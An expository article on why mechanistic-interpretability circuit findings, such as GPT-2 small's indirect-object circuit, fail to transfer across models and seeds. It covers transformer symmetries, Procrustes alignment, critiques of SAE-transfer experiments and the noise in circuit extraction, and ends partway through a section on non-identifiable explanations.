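# Why interpretability findings fail to transfer across models and seeds, and what would make two mechanisms the same

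## What a circuit finding says, and about which model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the outputs fit the data, so nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows. Interpretability researchers try to recover that procedure. They typically report a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections that they claim carries out one behaviour. They usually find it by analysing a single trained network, which leaves open what the finding implies about any other.

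### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

A much-studied example comes from GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Its value at any depth is the token's initial vector plus whatever the earlier layers have added.

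Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on every position separately. The attention part consists of heads, which move information from one position to another. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, a head adds to position $i$ the vector

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

The matrix $W_V$ picks out what the head reads, $W_O$ fixes the directions in which it writes, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. A head "attends" to $j$ when that weight is large. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so it makes sense to ask what a single head contributes. After the last layer, another matrix turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. Researchers label each head by its layer and its number within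 that layer, counting from zero, so 10.0 is the first head in layer 10.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". They called this task indirect-object identification (IOI). Over 100,000 sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

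They attributed most of this to 26 attention heads. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and record its position. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) carry that record to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to John. The name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Other heads detect the repetition by a second route, and two "negative" name movers make the right answer less likely, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.

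The evidence for such an account comes from interventions, the simplest of which is ablation, or switching a component off. Wang and colleagues found that setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, because later components may rely on its average value. They instead replaced the output with its mean over sentences built from the same template with three unrelated names. This erases which name the head was carrying but preserves the fact that it was carrying a name. When they ablated every head outside the circuit in this way, the remaining heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, a proportion called the circuit's faithfulness.

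Ablation shows whether a component matters, but not what information it holds. To find that out, researchers use an interchange intervention. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as running the network on one input while replacing the activations (the intermediate numbers) of some components with those a second, "donor" input produces. If the output switches to the answer that fits the donor, those components carry the answer. Wang and colleagues used a more selective version called path patching, which swaps activations only along chosen routes, such as from one head to the final logits.

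Their circuit is made of whole heads. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an earlier essay on image-recognition networks, built circuits out of finer parts called features. A feature in that essay is a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron, that responds to some property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's head. Two researchers may therefore mean different things by "the circuit" for a behaviour even before they compare two models.

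### Three readings of the same result

Read narrowly, the IOI result is an object-level finding, a claim about named parts of one trained model. The claim is that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 of GPT-2 small copy names to the output. Wang and colleagues tested this directly by feeding the heads name tokens. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

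Even so, the list of heads in the circuit is not fully settled. Ablating all the name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Wang and colleagues added eight of these "backup" heads to the circuit. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so faithfulness alone does not determine a unique set of heads. A targeted search also found groups of heads whose removal from both the 26-head circuit and the full model left a gap of up to 3.09 between their logit differences, which is most of the full model's original logit difference of 3.56.

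A stronger reading is that GPT-2 small runs a particular algorithm, which finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the one left. Matching outputs cannot establish this, since different algorithms can give the same answers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match. It places explanatory faithfulness at the second of the vision scientist David Marr's three levels, which are the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches it and the physical implementation.

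Wang and colleagues did test some intermediate steps. They replaced the outputs of the heads that detect repetition with outputs from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Swapping in a different name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect. So these heads mainly pass on a pointer to a position, which supports the algorithm and adds a detail that its verbal description leaves out. The account also predicts that if the model relies on detecting the repeated name, it should make more errors when a sentence repeats both names. On such sentences, it ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit. They also left the MLPs largely unexplained,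 although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

The broadest reading is that transformer language models, or some class of them, solve IOI this way. Experiments on GPT-2 small alone cannot establish that. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output. But not all of these heads attended to the two names, which suggested more complex behaviour than in the smaller model.

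In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) borrows two terms from psychology to distinguish research aims. Idiographic research describes an individual case, for which a list of heads may be enough. Nomothetic research looks for general laws and needs a sample that represents some population. Trott objects that interpretability research mostly looks for general laws, but nobody has said what a representative sample of language models would be.

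### What can change between two models

Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. This definition helps distinguish the comparisons that "another model" can refer to. Changing the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, changes the initial weights and often the order of the data, but not the architecture or dataset. Two checkpoints are weights saved at different points in the same training run. Changing a model's size changes its architecture, so the two models may not have the same number of attention heads to match up. Changing the model family, for example from GPT-2 to the Pythia suite of English language models, usually changes the architecture, data and training recipe.

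Comparing models across families can therefore show that they differ without showing why. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of how models of program code organise their circuits, faced this problem because any difference between its two models could have come from the corpus, the course of training, the architecture or the initial weights. To isolate one factor, researchers need models that differ only in that factor. Pythia provides such models on a small scale. Trott could use nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with checkpoints from throughout training.

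### The universality hypothesis

The idea that findings should carry over across models is called universality. Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as the last of three deliberately speculative claims: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in several image networks with different designs, including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and VGG19, but they called this evidence anecdotal. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, can respond to much the same images and still be different features. They wrote that a proper test would characterise features over several layers in many models and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

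Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. The strong version is that all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. The weak version is that common principles underlie the models, but each model implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They interpreted their experiments with small networks trained on group arithmetic as evidence for the weak version and against the strong one, and concluded that interpreting a single network is not enough to understand a behaviour across networks.

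The two versions of universality support different inferences from the IOI result. If strong universality held, a model trained like GPT-2 small should contain counterparts of its name movers and S-inhibition heads, connected in the same way. Under weak universality, we can expect the models to share a principle, but we have to identify the parts again in each one. *What, Where, and How* draws a different distinction. Its two models had dedicated circuitry for the same concepts, but they processed those concepts at different depths and built up the circuits differently over layers. Two models are weak evidence for a general rule, but the result suggests that whether "the circuit" is universal can depend on which aspect of it is compared.

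If findings don't transfer, researchers have to study each new model from the start, as well as each retrained copy of an old one. Chughtai and colleagues point out that if universality holds, lessons from small models will transfer to the large ones that people use; if it fails, the field should turn to automated methods that can interpret those large models directly. Olah and colleagues thought research could continue without universality, but researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. The lack of transfer might not matter to an auditor who has only one deployed model to examine.

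*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) asks which explanations are real if mechanisms do not recur across training runs that end in the same behaviour. This question seems to conflate whether a finding is true of one model with whether it explains models in general. A mechanism can be present in one model and absent from the next, and the finding is still true of the first model even though it does not explain why models in general have the ability.

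### When two mechanisms count as the same

Neither version of the universality hypothesis can be tested until "analogous" is defined precisely. An identity criterion is a rule that specifies when mechanisms in two models count as the same, which differences to ignore, and what would count as a mismatch.

Two mechanisms can be the same even if their heads have different labels, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. They can also differ while producing the same outputs. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two rely on counting. Transformers built to run these procedures all reached at least 96% accuracy, so they would count as one mechanism if matching outputs were the only requirement.

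Sun and Toneva's own criterion lies in between. Two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. This criterion doesn't depend on how many components a model uses or where they are. Trott lists five respects in which circuits may correspond, including function and position, rather than giving a single rule.

The choice of rule can change whether two real models count as having the same circuit. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium and found hints that its circuit differed from GPT-2 small's. Sun and Toneva report that Merullo and colleagues later found the same circuit in both models. The brevity of the first look may fully explain the disagreement. Still, a head that attends to an unexpected token while serving the same purpose counts as a difference under one rule but not under another.

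When a circuit from one model appears to be missing in a second, the cause may be changed labels, noisy extraction or a different computation.

The least serious reason a finding may fail to transfer is that the labels have changed. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who finds two "noun phrase heads", numbers 1 and 2 in layer 4 of the smallest Pythia model. A model retrained from another seed may have heads that do the same job, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same numbers. Directions have this problem too. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, does not change the model's behaviour.

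Extraction is noisy because circuit-finding methods work from a limited set of prompts, and a different set yields a different circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits extracted from separate halves of the same prompts. The circuits shared 0.58 of the connections found in either one. This is well above chance, since random sets of the same size would have shared 0.026. But an overlap of 0.58 between circuits from two different models would not be evidence that the models differ.

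The remaining possibility is that the models compute the answer in different ways, as when one sorts and the other counts. This is the only explanation in which the mechanisms themselves differ, and an observed mismatch is weak evidence for it until researchers have aligned the labels and measured the noise. A mismatch that remains after both checks may still need interpreting. He et al. compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture, trained by one recipe from different seeds, all at least 98.9% accurate on IOI. GPT-2 small needed three heads to carry the answer, while each of the others needed two. The circuits have different parts, but two heads in one model could be running the same algorithm as three in another.

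## Labels and coordinates that change with every training run

A symmetry of a neural network is a change to its weights that leaves its output the same for every input. Transformers have many symmetries, so head numbers and directions can change between training runs even when the mechanism does not. Researchers can write these symmetries out exactly and use them to undo some of the differences before comparing two models.

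### The symmetries of a transformer

The simplest symmetry comes from the order of the attention heads, which doesn't affect the result because a layer only adds up their outputs. A layer with 12 heads can store them in about 479 million orders and compute the same function with each.

The neurons of an MLP can also change places. An MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. If we swap two neurons together with their incoming and outgoing weights, the output stays the same. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. A general rotation would mix the neurons before the function acts on them, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that changing the weights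 cannot fully compensate for this. A neuron's position in the layer is therefore arbitrary, but every reordered copy contains the same neurons.

Some nonlinear functions also allow a neuron's weights to be rescaled without changing the network's output. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. The same works for any positive factor. GELU, the smoother function used in GPT-2, does not have this property. Many recent models use a gated MLP, which multiplies the output of a nonlinear "gate" by the output of a linear branch. Li and Shen (2026) show in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* that the linear branch allows exact rescaling by any nonzero factor, as long as the gate stays fixed.

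Inside an attention head there is a continuous range of equivalent weights. The attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$ depends on the dot product of a query, $W_Q x_i$, and a key, $W_K x_j$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(M W_Q x_i)^\top (M^{-\top} W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$$

so $M$ has no effect on the result. This holds exactly in GPT-2 if the bias terms, constants that the model adds to queries and keys, change along with the matrices. Many newer models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes position by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates through an angle that depends on the position. According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), $M$ must then commute with those rotations, which leaves one rotation and one scale factor for each pair. In a head with 64 query coordinates, this cuts the free numbers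 in $M$ from 4,096 to 64. Some models also use grouped-query attention, where several heads share the same keys and values. These heads cannot change independently, so there is one choice of $M$ per group.

The value and output matrices have a similar freedom. Replacing $W_V$ with $M W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O M^{-1}$ leaves their product $W_O W_V$ unchanged. RoPE does not act on the values, so it does not restrict $M$. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that a head's output can identify only the product, not the two matrices separately. These freedoms are a reason to compare heads through $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) uses such products to describe heads without choosing a basis inside them.

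Measures that treat a head's query and key matrices separately can mislead. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) considers scaling up the query matrix and scaling down the key matrix by the same factor. The head still computes the same function, but one matrix's gradient grows and the other's shrinks. Ranking heads by gradient size could therefore give different results for two models that compute the same function.

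The last symmetry is the rotation of the residual stream that Elhage and colleagues described. We have to rewrite the model slightly before this symmetry holds, because a transformer normalises the stream before each attention or MLP layer reads it. One common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. A rotation preserves length, so rotating the vector before or after the division gives the same result. The gains break the symmetry because they stretch the vector along particular axes. But we can fold them into the matrix that reads the vector next without changing what the model computes.

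LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and Pythia use, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This singles out one direction, the one in which all coordinates are equal. Li and Shen deal with it by removing that direction from everything the layers write to the stream, after which LayerNorm acts like RMSNorm. We can then pick any orthogonal matrix $G$ (a matrix that preserves lengths and angles) and replace

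$$x \to Gx, \qquad W_{\text{read}} \to W_{\text{read}} G^\top, \qquad W_{\text{write}} \to G W_{\text{write}}$$

The same $G$ has to apply in every layer, because all the layers share one stream. The argument also holds only if normalisation comes before each part. In designs that normalise the stream itself after each part, the gains act on the vector passed on to later layers, so the next matrix cannot absorb them.

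### A two-dimensional example

Suppose model A has a two-dimensional residual stream, which starts at $(1, 0)$ for some IOI prompt. Head 0 adds $(2, 0)$ and head 1 adds $(0, 1)$, so the final vector is $(3, 1)$. The first coordinate is the model's score for "Mary" over "John", so the model answers "Mary" with a score of 3.

We make model B by storing the two heads in the opposite order and rotating the stream by 90 degrees, which turns every vector $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. The final vector is now $(-1, 3)$, and the output matrix takes the score from the second coordinate instead of the first. The score is still 3, and the two models give the same output on every other prompt too.

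Removing head 0 from model A lowers the score from 3 to 1, but removing head 0 from model B leaves it at 3, because B's head 0 is the one that doesn't affect the score. A researcher might also find a steering vector, which changes a model's behaviour when added to the residual stream. Adding $(-4, 0)$ to A's final vector gives $(-1, 1)$, so the score becomes $-1$ and the answer flips to "John". Adding the same vector in B gives $(-5, 3)$ and leaves the score at 3. If the steering vector is first rotated to $(0, -4)$, B's final vector becomes $(-1, -1)$ and the answer flips as it did in A.

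### Estimating the rotation

We knew the rotation in this example because we chose it. For two independently trained models, researchers have to estimate it, and the models may not be related by a rotation at all. They run both models on the same text and collect the activations in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per token. They usually subtract the average activation first. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find

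$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \|XR - Y\|_F^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Since $R$ preserves lengths, this distance equals

$$\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top X^\top Y)$$

and only the last term depends on $R$. A singular value decomposition writes $X^\top Y$ as $U \Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then becomes $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma V^\top R^\top U)$. The matrix $V^\top R^\top U$ is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when it is the identity. That gives the solution $R = UV^\top$.

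This calculation returns an orthogonal matrix even if the two models have nothing in common, so finding a best $R$ is not evidence that the models match. Researchers have to check what they can transfer with $R$.

### McCann's experiments

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tried to transfer a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The SAE's encoder computes how strongly each feature is present in an activation. Its decoder has one column per feature, which gives the direction to add for that feature. McCann scored the reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy, 0 for always guessing the average activation, and negative for anything worse.

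The first models were two-layer transformers with 104,448 parameters and a 64-dimensional residual stream. They read sequences of three kinds of brackets and output, at every position, the current bracket, the nesting depth and whether the sequence was still valid. Five seeds shared frozen input and output weights, so only the layers in between could differ. The second set was nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a six-layer language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. These seeds shared no weights. McCann trained an SAE on one seed, applied it to the others, and repeated the test after rotating their activations with a Procrustes fit.

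| Comparison between seeds | Bracket models with shared input and output weights | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, SAE moved unchanged | Negative at every internal site | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of feature strengths, no rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.009 to 0.075 |
| Correlation of feature strengths after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
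| Mean cosine between matched decoder columns, no rotation reported | 0.89 | 0.91 to 0.93 |

The unrotated SAE failed at every Pythia site from the third layer onward, and one rotation for each model pair and site repaired most of the loss. Shared input and output weights don't explain the repair, because rotation also worked on five more bracket models that McCann trained with nothing in common. It raised their scores from between −1.53 and −0.58 to between 0.965 and 0.987.

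In a single-author preprint, McCann proposes the "rotation hypothesis" that transformers of the same architecture learn the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. McCann also claims that this rotation is statistically indistinguishable from a uniformly random one. The preprint's results support a weaker conclusion than the hypothesis.

High explained variance is easy to get. In McCann's baseline, random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the bracket models' activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98, only slightly below the rotated activations. McCann uses this baseline to show how badly the unrotated transfer fails, but it also means that a rotation could score nearly as well by aligning the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not the individual features correspond. A useful control, which the preprint does not report, would fit a rotation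 to the covariances alone, without pairing the two models' activations on the same tokens.

The correlations of feature strengths are a better test, since they measure whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. They rise a lot after rotation, which is evidence that the models share some structure, but they remain far below the 0.96 to 1.00 that McCann found when comparing a bracket model with itself. On Pythia, between 15% and 51% of features reached a correlation of 0.5 after rotation, depending on the site. McCann says rotation explains most of the difference between seeds and leaves a small remainder, but the remainder on Pythia doesn't look small. At most sites, a feature's strength in one model is only a moderate guide to its strength in the other.

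The claim that the rotation is uniformly random rests on weaker tests than the preprint suggests. One test measures the distance between $R$ and the identity matrix, which averaged 31.99 on Pythia, compared with about 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. But the squared distance is $2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, so this result only shows that the trace of $R$ is near zero. Any reordering of the coordinates that moves all of them would give exactly 32. McCann therefore also compared $R$ with its nearest reordering, which was only 7% closer than the identity, and compared the eigenvalues of $R$ with those of random rotations. The eigenvalue test gave a p-value of about 1.000, which means only that it detected no difference. It also assumes independent draws, but the eigenvalues of a single matrix are not independent. A Procrustes fit to unrelated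 activations could also produce a random-looking $R$. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about the preprint, McCann asks readers to scrutinise the claim of uniform randomness in particular.

### The unexplained decoder cosines

McCann's preprint reports decoder cosines above 0.9, which are hard to reconcile with a random rotation. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between a direction and its randomly rotated copy typically has a magnitude of about 0.04. Matching raises this a little, because each feature is compared with many candidates, but with a dictionary of 4,096 features, the best match for a random direction would have a cosine of roughly 0.16.

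According to the preprint, McCann trained a separate SAE on each seed and paired the decoder columns by cosine similarity, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one matching. McCann doesn't mention rotating the columns first. McCann's explanation is that the decoders align while the encoders take their input from a rotated frame. However, an SAE's decoder has to reconstruct activations in the same coordinates that its encoder receives, so if the activations rotate, we would expect the decoder columns to rotate with them.

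One possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same initial weights and their decoder columns moved little during training. The SAEs would then match each other regardless of what the two models had learned. The preprint does not report whether they shared an extraction seed, the number that fixes an SAE's random choices, so the tension is unresolved. The result is more surprising because *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that SAEs often learn quite different dictionaries from the same data when only the extraction seed changes.

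### Steering vectors and checkpoints

McCann also moved steering vectors between seeds without rotating them. In the bracket models, a vector that shifted the reported depth worked equally well in other seeds, probably because the shared output weights fixed its direction. A vector that suppressed the "invalid" signal needed about four times the dose in other seeds. At a low dose, a vector meant to amplify the signal for closing brackets had no effect in its own model but lowered accuracy by 0.183 in the others.

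McCann calls this third pattern "inverted" transfer and reports it for all three Pythia vectors, which represented sentiment, a preference between names and the size of numbers. The vectors changed the outputs of other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of their own model. McCann says they pushed the other models in the opposite direction, but the Pythia measurements cannot show this. They use KL divergence, which measures how much the output probabilities change and is never negative, so it does not indicate the direction of the change. A random rotation would make a copied vector nearly perpendicular to the intended direction, so there is no reason to expect a reversal.

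According to the preprint's abstract, a Procrustes fit transfers both SAEs and steering vectors. But the preprint reports no experiment with rotated steering vectors, and the post lists their success as a prediction. The two-dimensional example shows why rotation should help if one model is an exact rotated copy of the other. Whether it helps for models trained from different seeds is untested.

McCann applied the same method to two checkpoints of one Pythia run, at steps 3,000 and 143,000. An SAE moved between them had an explained variance of −0.86, which rose to 0.73 after rotation. Without transfer, the explained variance was 0.907. The test covered one layer of one seed, and McCann calls it the most dubious part of the work.

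### Aligning the weights

Procrustes aligns activations, while other methods align weights, usually to merge two models by averaging them. If two networks differ only in the order of their neurons, a plain average mixes unrelated neurons, and the resulting network performs badly. Researchers measure this increase in loss with the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises above the average of the two models' losses along the straight line between their weights.

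Git Re-Basin, a 2022 method by Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, reorders one network's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to another's. For a single hidden layer, this is a linear assignment problem that the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly. Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to attention in 2025. They kept the reordering for MLPs but rotated the query, key, value and output matrices inside each head, so that matching two heads becomes a Procrustes problem. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) added one orthogonal matrix for the whole residual stream. It also used "learned matching", which trains the alignment to lower the merged model's loss.

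Li and Shen compared these approaches on pairs of Pythia models. With 160 million parameters, matching the weights by distance lowered the barrier only from 6.28 to 6.04. Learned matching cut it to 0.39, and adjusting both models at once cut it to 0.18. At 410 million parameters, weight matching raised the barrier from 4.99 to 5.65, but learned matching on both models reduced it to 0.37. A large difference after weight matching is therefore poor evidence that two models compute different things, because the search may have missed a better alignment.

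A low barrier also doesn't prove that two models compute the same thing. Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on held-out text from it. For the 410-million-parameter pair, a merge weighted nine to one predicted this text better than either original, which suggests that training the alignment partly adapted the merged model to WikiText. The merges did much worse on other tests. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original 410-million-parameter model answered 81.5% correctly, while the aligned merge answered 60%. One model in each pair was also trained on a version of the data with duplicates removed, so these results don't isolate the effect of the seed.

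McCann also tried to align the weights of the bracket models by reordering heads, rotating within heads, reordering and rescaling neurons, and rotating the residual stream. The largest mean squared difference in any weight matrix remained between 0.26 and 0.30, against a target of 0.001 set in advance. Adding activation matching to the objective made both the weights and the activations fit worse.

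McCann then used the effects of ablating ten components in one seed to predict the effects in the aligned copies of the others, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69. Correlations this low are hard to reconcile with the rotation hypothesis, because a symmetry cannot change the effect of ablating a whole head or MLP that is correctly matched. The search started from only 16 random head orderings out of a possible 576, so it may have paired some heads wrongly. If it paired them correctly, the seeds divide the computation differently among their components.

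## How much a circuit varies before the model changes

Circuit extraction remains noisy even after correcting for labels and rotations. The same weights can yield many circuits for one behaviour, and the differences among them are the baseline for any comparison between two models.

Most automated methods start with prompts that show the behaviour, each paired with a corrupted prompt in which a small change alters the right answer. They then score each edge (a connection between two components) by how much the output would change if that edge carried its value from the corrupted prompt. They average the scores over the prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges. Exact scores need a separate run of the model for every edge, so many studies use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the scores from gradients, or EAP-IG, which averages the gradients along a path between the two prompts.

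### Overlap and the chance baseline

The usual measure of how similar two circuits are is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose two circuits from GPT-2 small have 200 edges each and share 15 of them. Together they contain 200 + 200 − 15 = 385 different edges, so $J$ = 15/385, or about 0.039.

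Whether this is low depends on how many edges the circuits could have contained. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small when each head's query, key and value have separate inputs. Two random sets of $k$ edges from a total of $|E|$ share $k^2/|E|$ edges on average, so their index is about

$$\frac{k^2/|E|}{2k - k^2/|E|} = \frac{k}{2|E| - k}$$

For $k = 200$, the overlap expected by chance is 1.2 shared edges, or an index of 0.0031. The two circuits in the example overlap about 13 times as much as expected by chance, although 185 of the 200 edges in each are missing from the other. In a graph this large, two circuits can easily exceed chance overlap and still share few edges.

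The index also depends on circuit size. Larger circuits overlap more by chance, and the index can never reach 1 for circuits of different sizes. If a 10-edge circuit lies inside a 10,000-edge circuit, their index is 0.001.

### Choices that change the circuit

Mahale varied seven choices in every combination, using GPT-2 small and the IOI task. Each option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required score. Mahale then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act, such as that early layers produce the behaviour and that the computation is widely distributed. The "flip rate" is the probability that two combinations picked at random give different statements. It was 0.732 overall, and fixing any one choice lowered it only partly:

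| Choice | What it decides | Flip rate after fixing it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | How to score a circuit's output | 0.594 |
| Ablation | What replaces the values on edges outside the circuit | 0.701 |
| Discovery objective | Which quantity to use when scoring edges | 0.702 |
| Size threshold | How well a circuit must score, which determines its size | 0.707 |
| Corruption | How to build the contrasting prompts | 0.709 |
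| Prompt variant | Which wording to use | 0.723 |
| Extraction seed | Which prompts to sample | 0.731 |

The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, attributed the behaviour to early layers. The next, from 28%, attributed it to late layers.

Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among circuits of the same size, the flip rate was 0.2746, compared with 0.4230 for random circuits of matching sizes. The extracted circuits therefore carry information about where the computation happens, but more than a quarter of the same-size pairs still disagree. Up to 200 edges, extracted circuits produced more consistent statements than random ones. But between 500 and 2,000 edges they produced less consistent ones, because random circuits of that size touch almost every component and so nearly always produce the same statement.

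Circuit size also affects Mahale's finding that the median pair of circuits shares only 4% of its edges. By Mahale's counts, one circuit is at least 25 times the size of the other in about 47% of the pairs. Those pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4% even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one. The low median is therefore poor evidence that the methods find different parts of the model. The study also covers only one model and one task, though Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m.

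In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much an edge's effect varies across prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of the exact effect was often close to half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. An average over a few hundred prompts can therefore leave many edges near the cut-off, where a small change in the data moves them in or out of the circuit.

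To measure the effect on whole circuits, the researchers drew 100 bootstrap samples, which are datasets of the original size made by sampling the original prompts with replacement. They did this for three tasks, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits from different bootstrap samples had a mean Jaccard index of 0.561, compared with 0.790 for circuits from newly generated datasets and 0.799 for circuits from paraphrased prompts.

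New data changed the circuits less than bootstrap resampling did, which is odd because a bootstrap is meant to imitate collecting new data. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is robust to changes in wording while individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise, but this doesn't explain why fresh samples would be less noisy than resampled ones. They also did not paraphrase one of the three tasks, so the averages don't cover the same cases. They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean index under bootstrap resampling is above 0.8, a threshold their own circuits did not reach on average.

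Changing the method had larger effects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they extracted circuits for a task where the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt. Two settings of EAP-IG gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, but had a Jaccard index of only 0.086. One circuit had 28 edges and the other 10, so the index could not have been higher than 0.36. Their IOI circuits for the same model had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Because these circuits don't reproduce the model's behaviour, low overlap between them is weak evidence about the mechanism behind it.

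Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared the effect of changing the method with the effect of changing the task. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using both EAP-IG and relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different rule for passing credit back through the layers. When the circuits consisted of whole heads and MLPs, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. A researcher comparing circuits from two papers could therefore mistake a difference in method for a difference in mechanism.

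### Many explanations of a tiny network

More prompts and exact scores could remove some of this variation. They would not help if several explanations were equally good, which statisticians call non-identifiability. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested for it in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

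One strategy in interpretability is to find a circuit and then explain it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate by dividing its activations into a low range for 0 and a high range for 1. A reading of a circuit is valid if every gate's value follows from the values of the gates in the layer before it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

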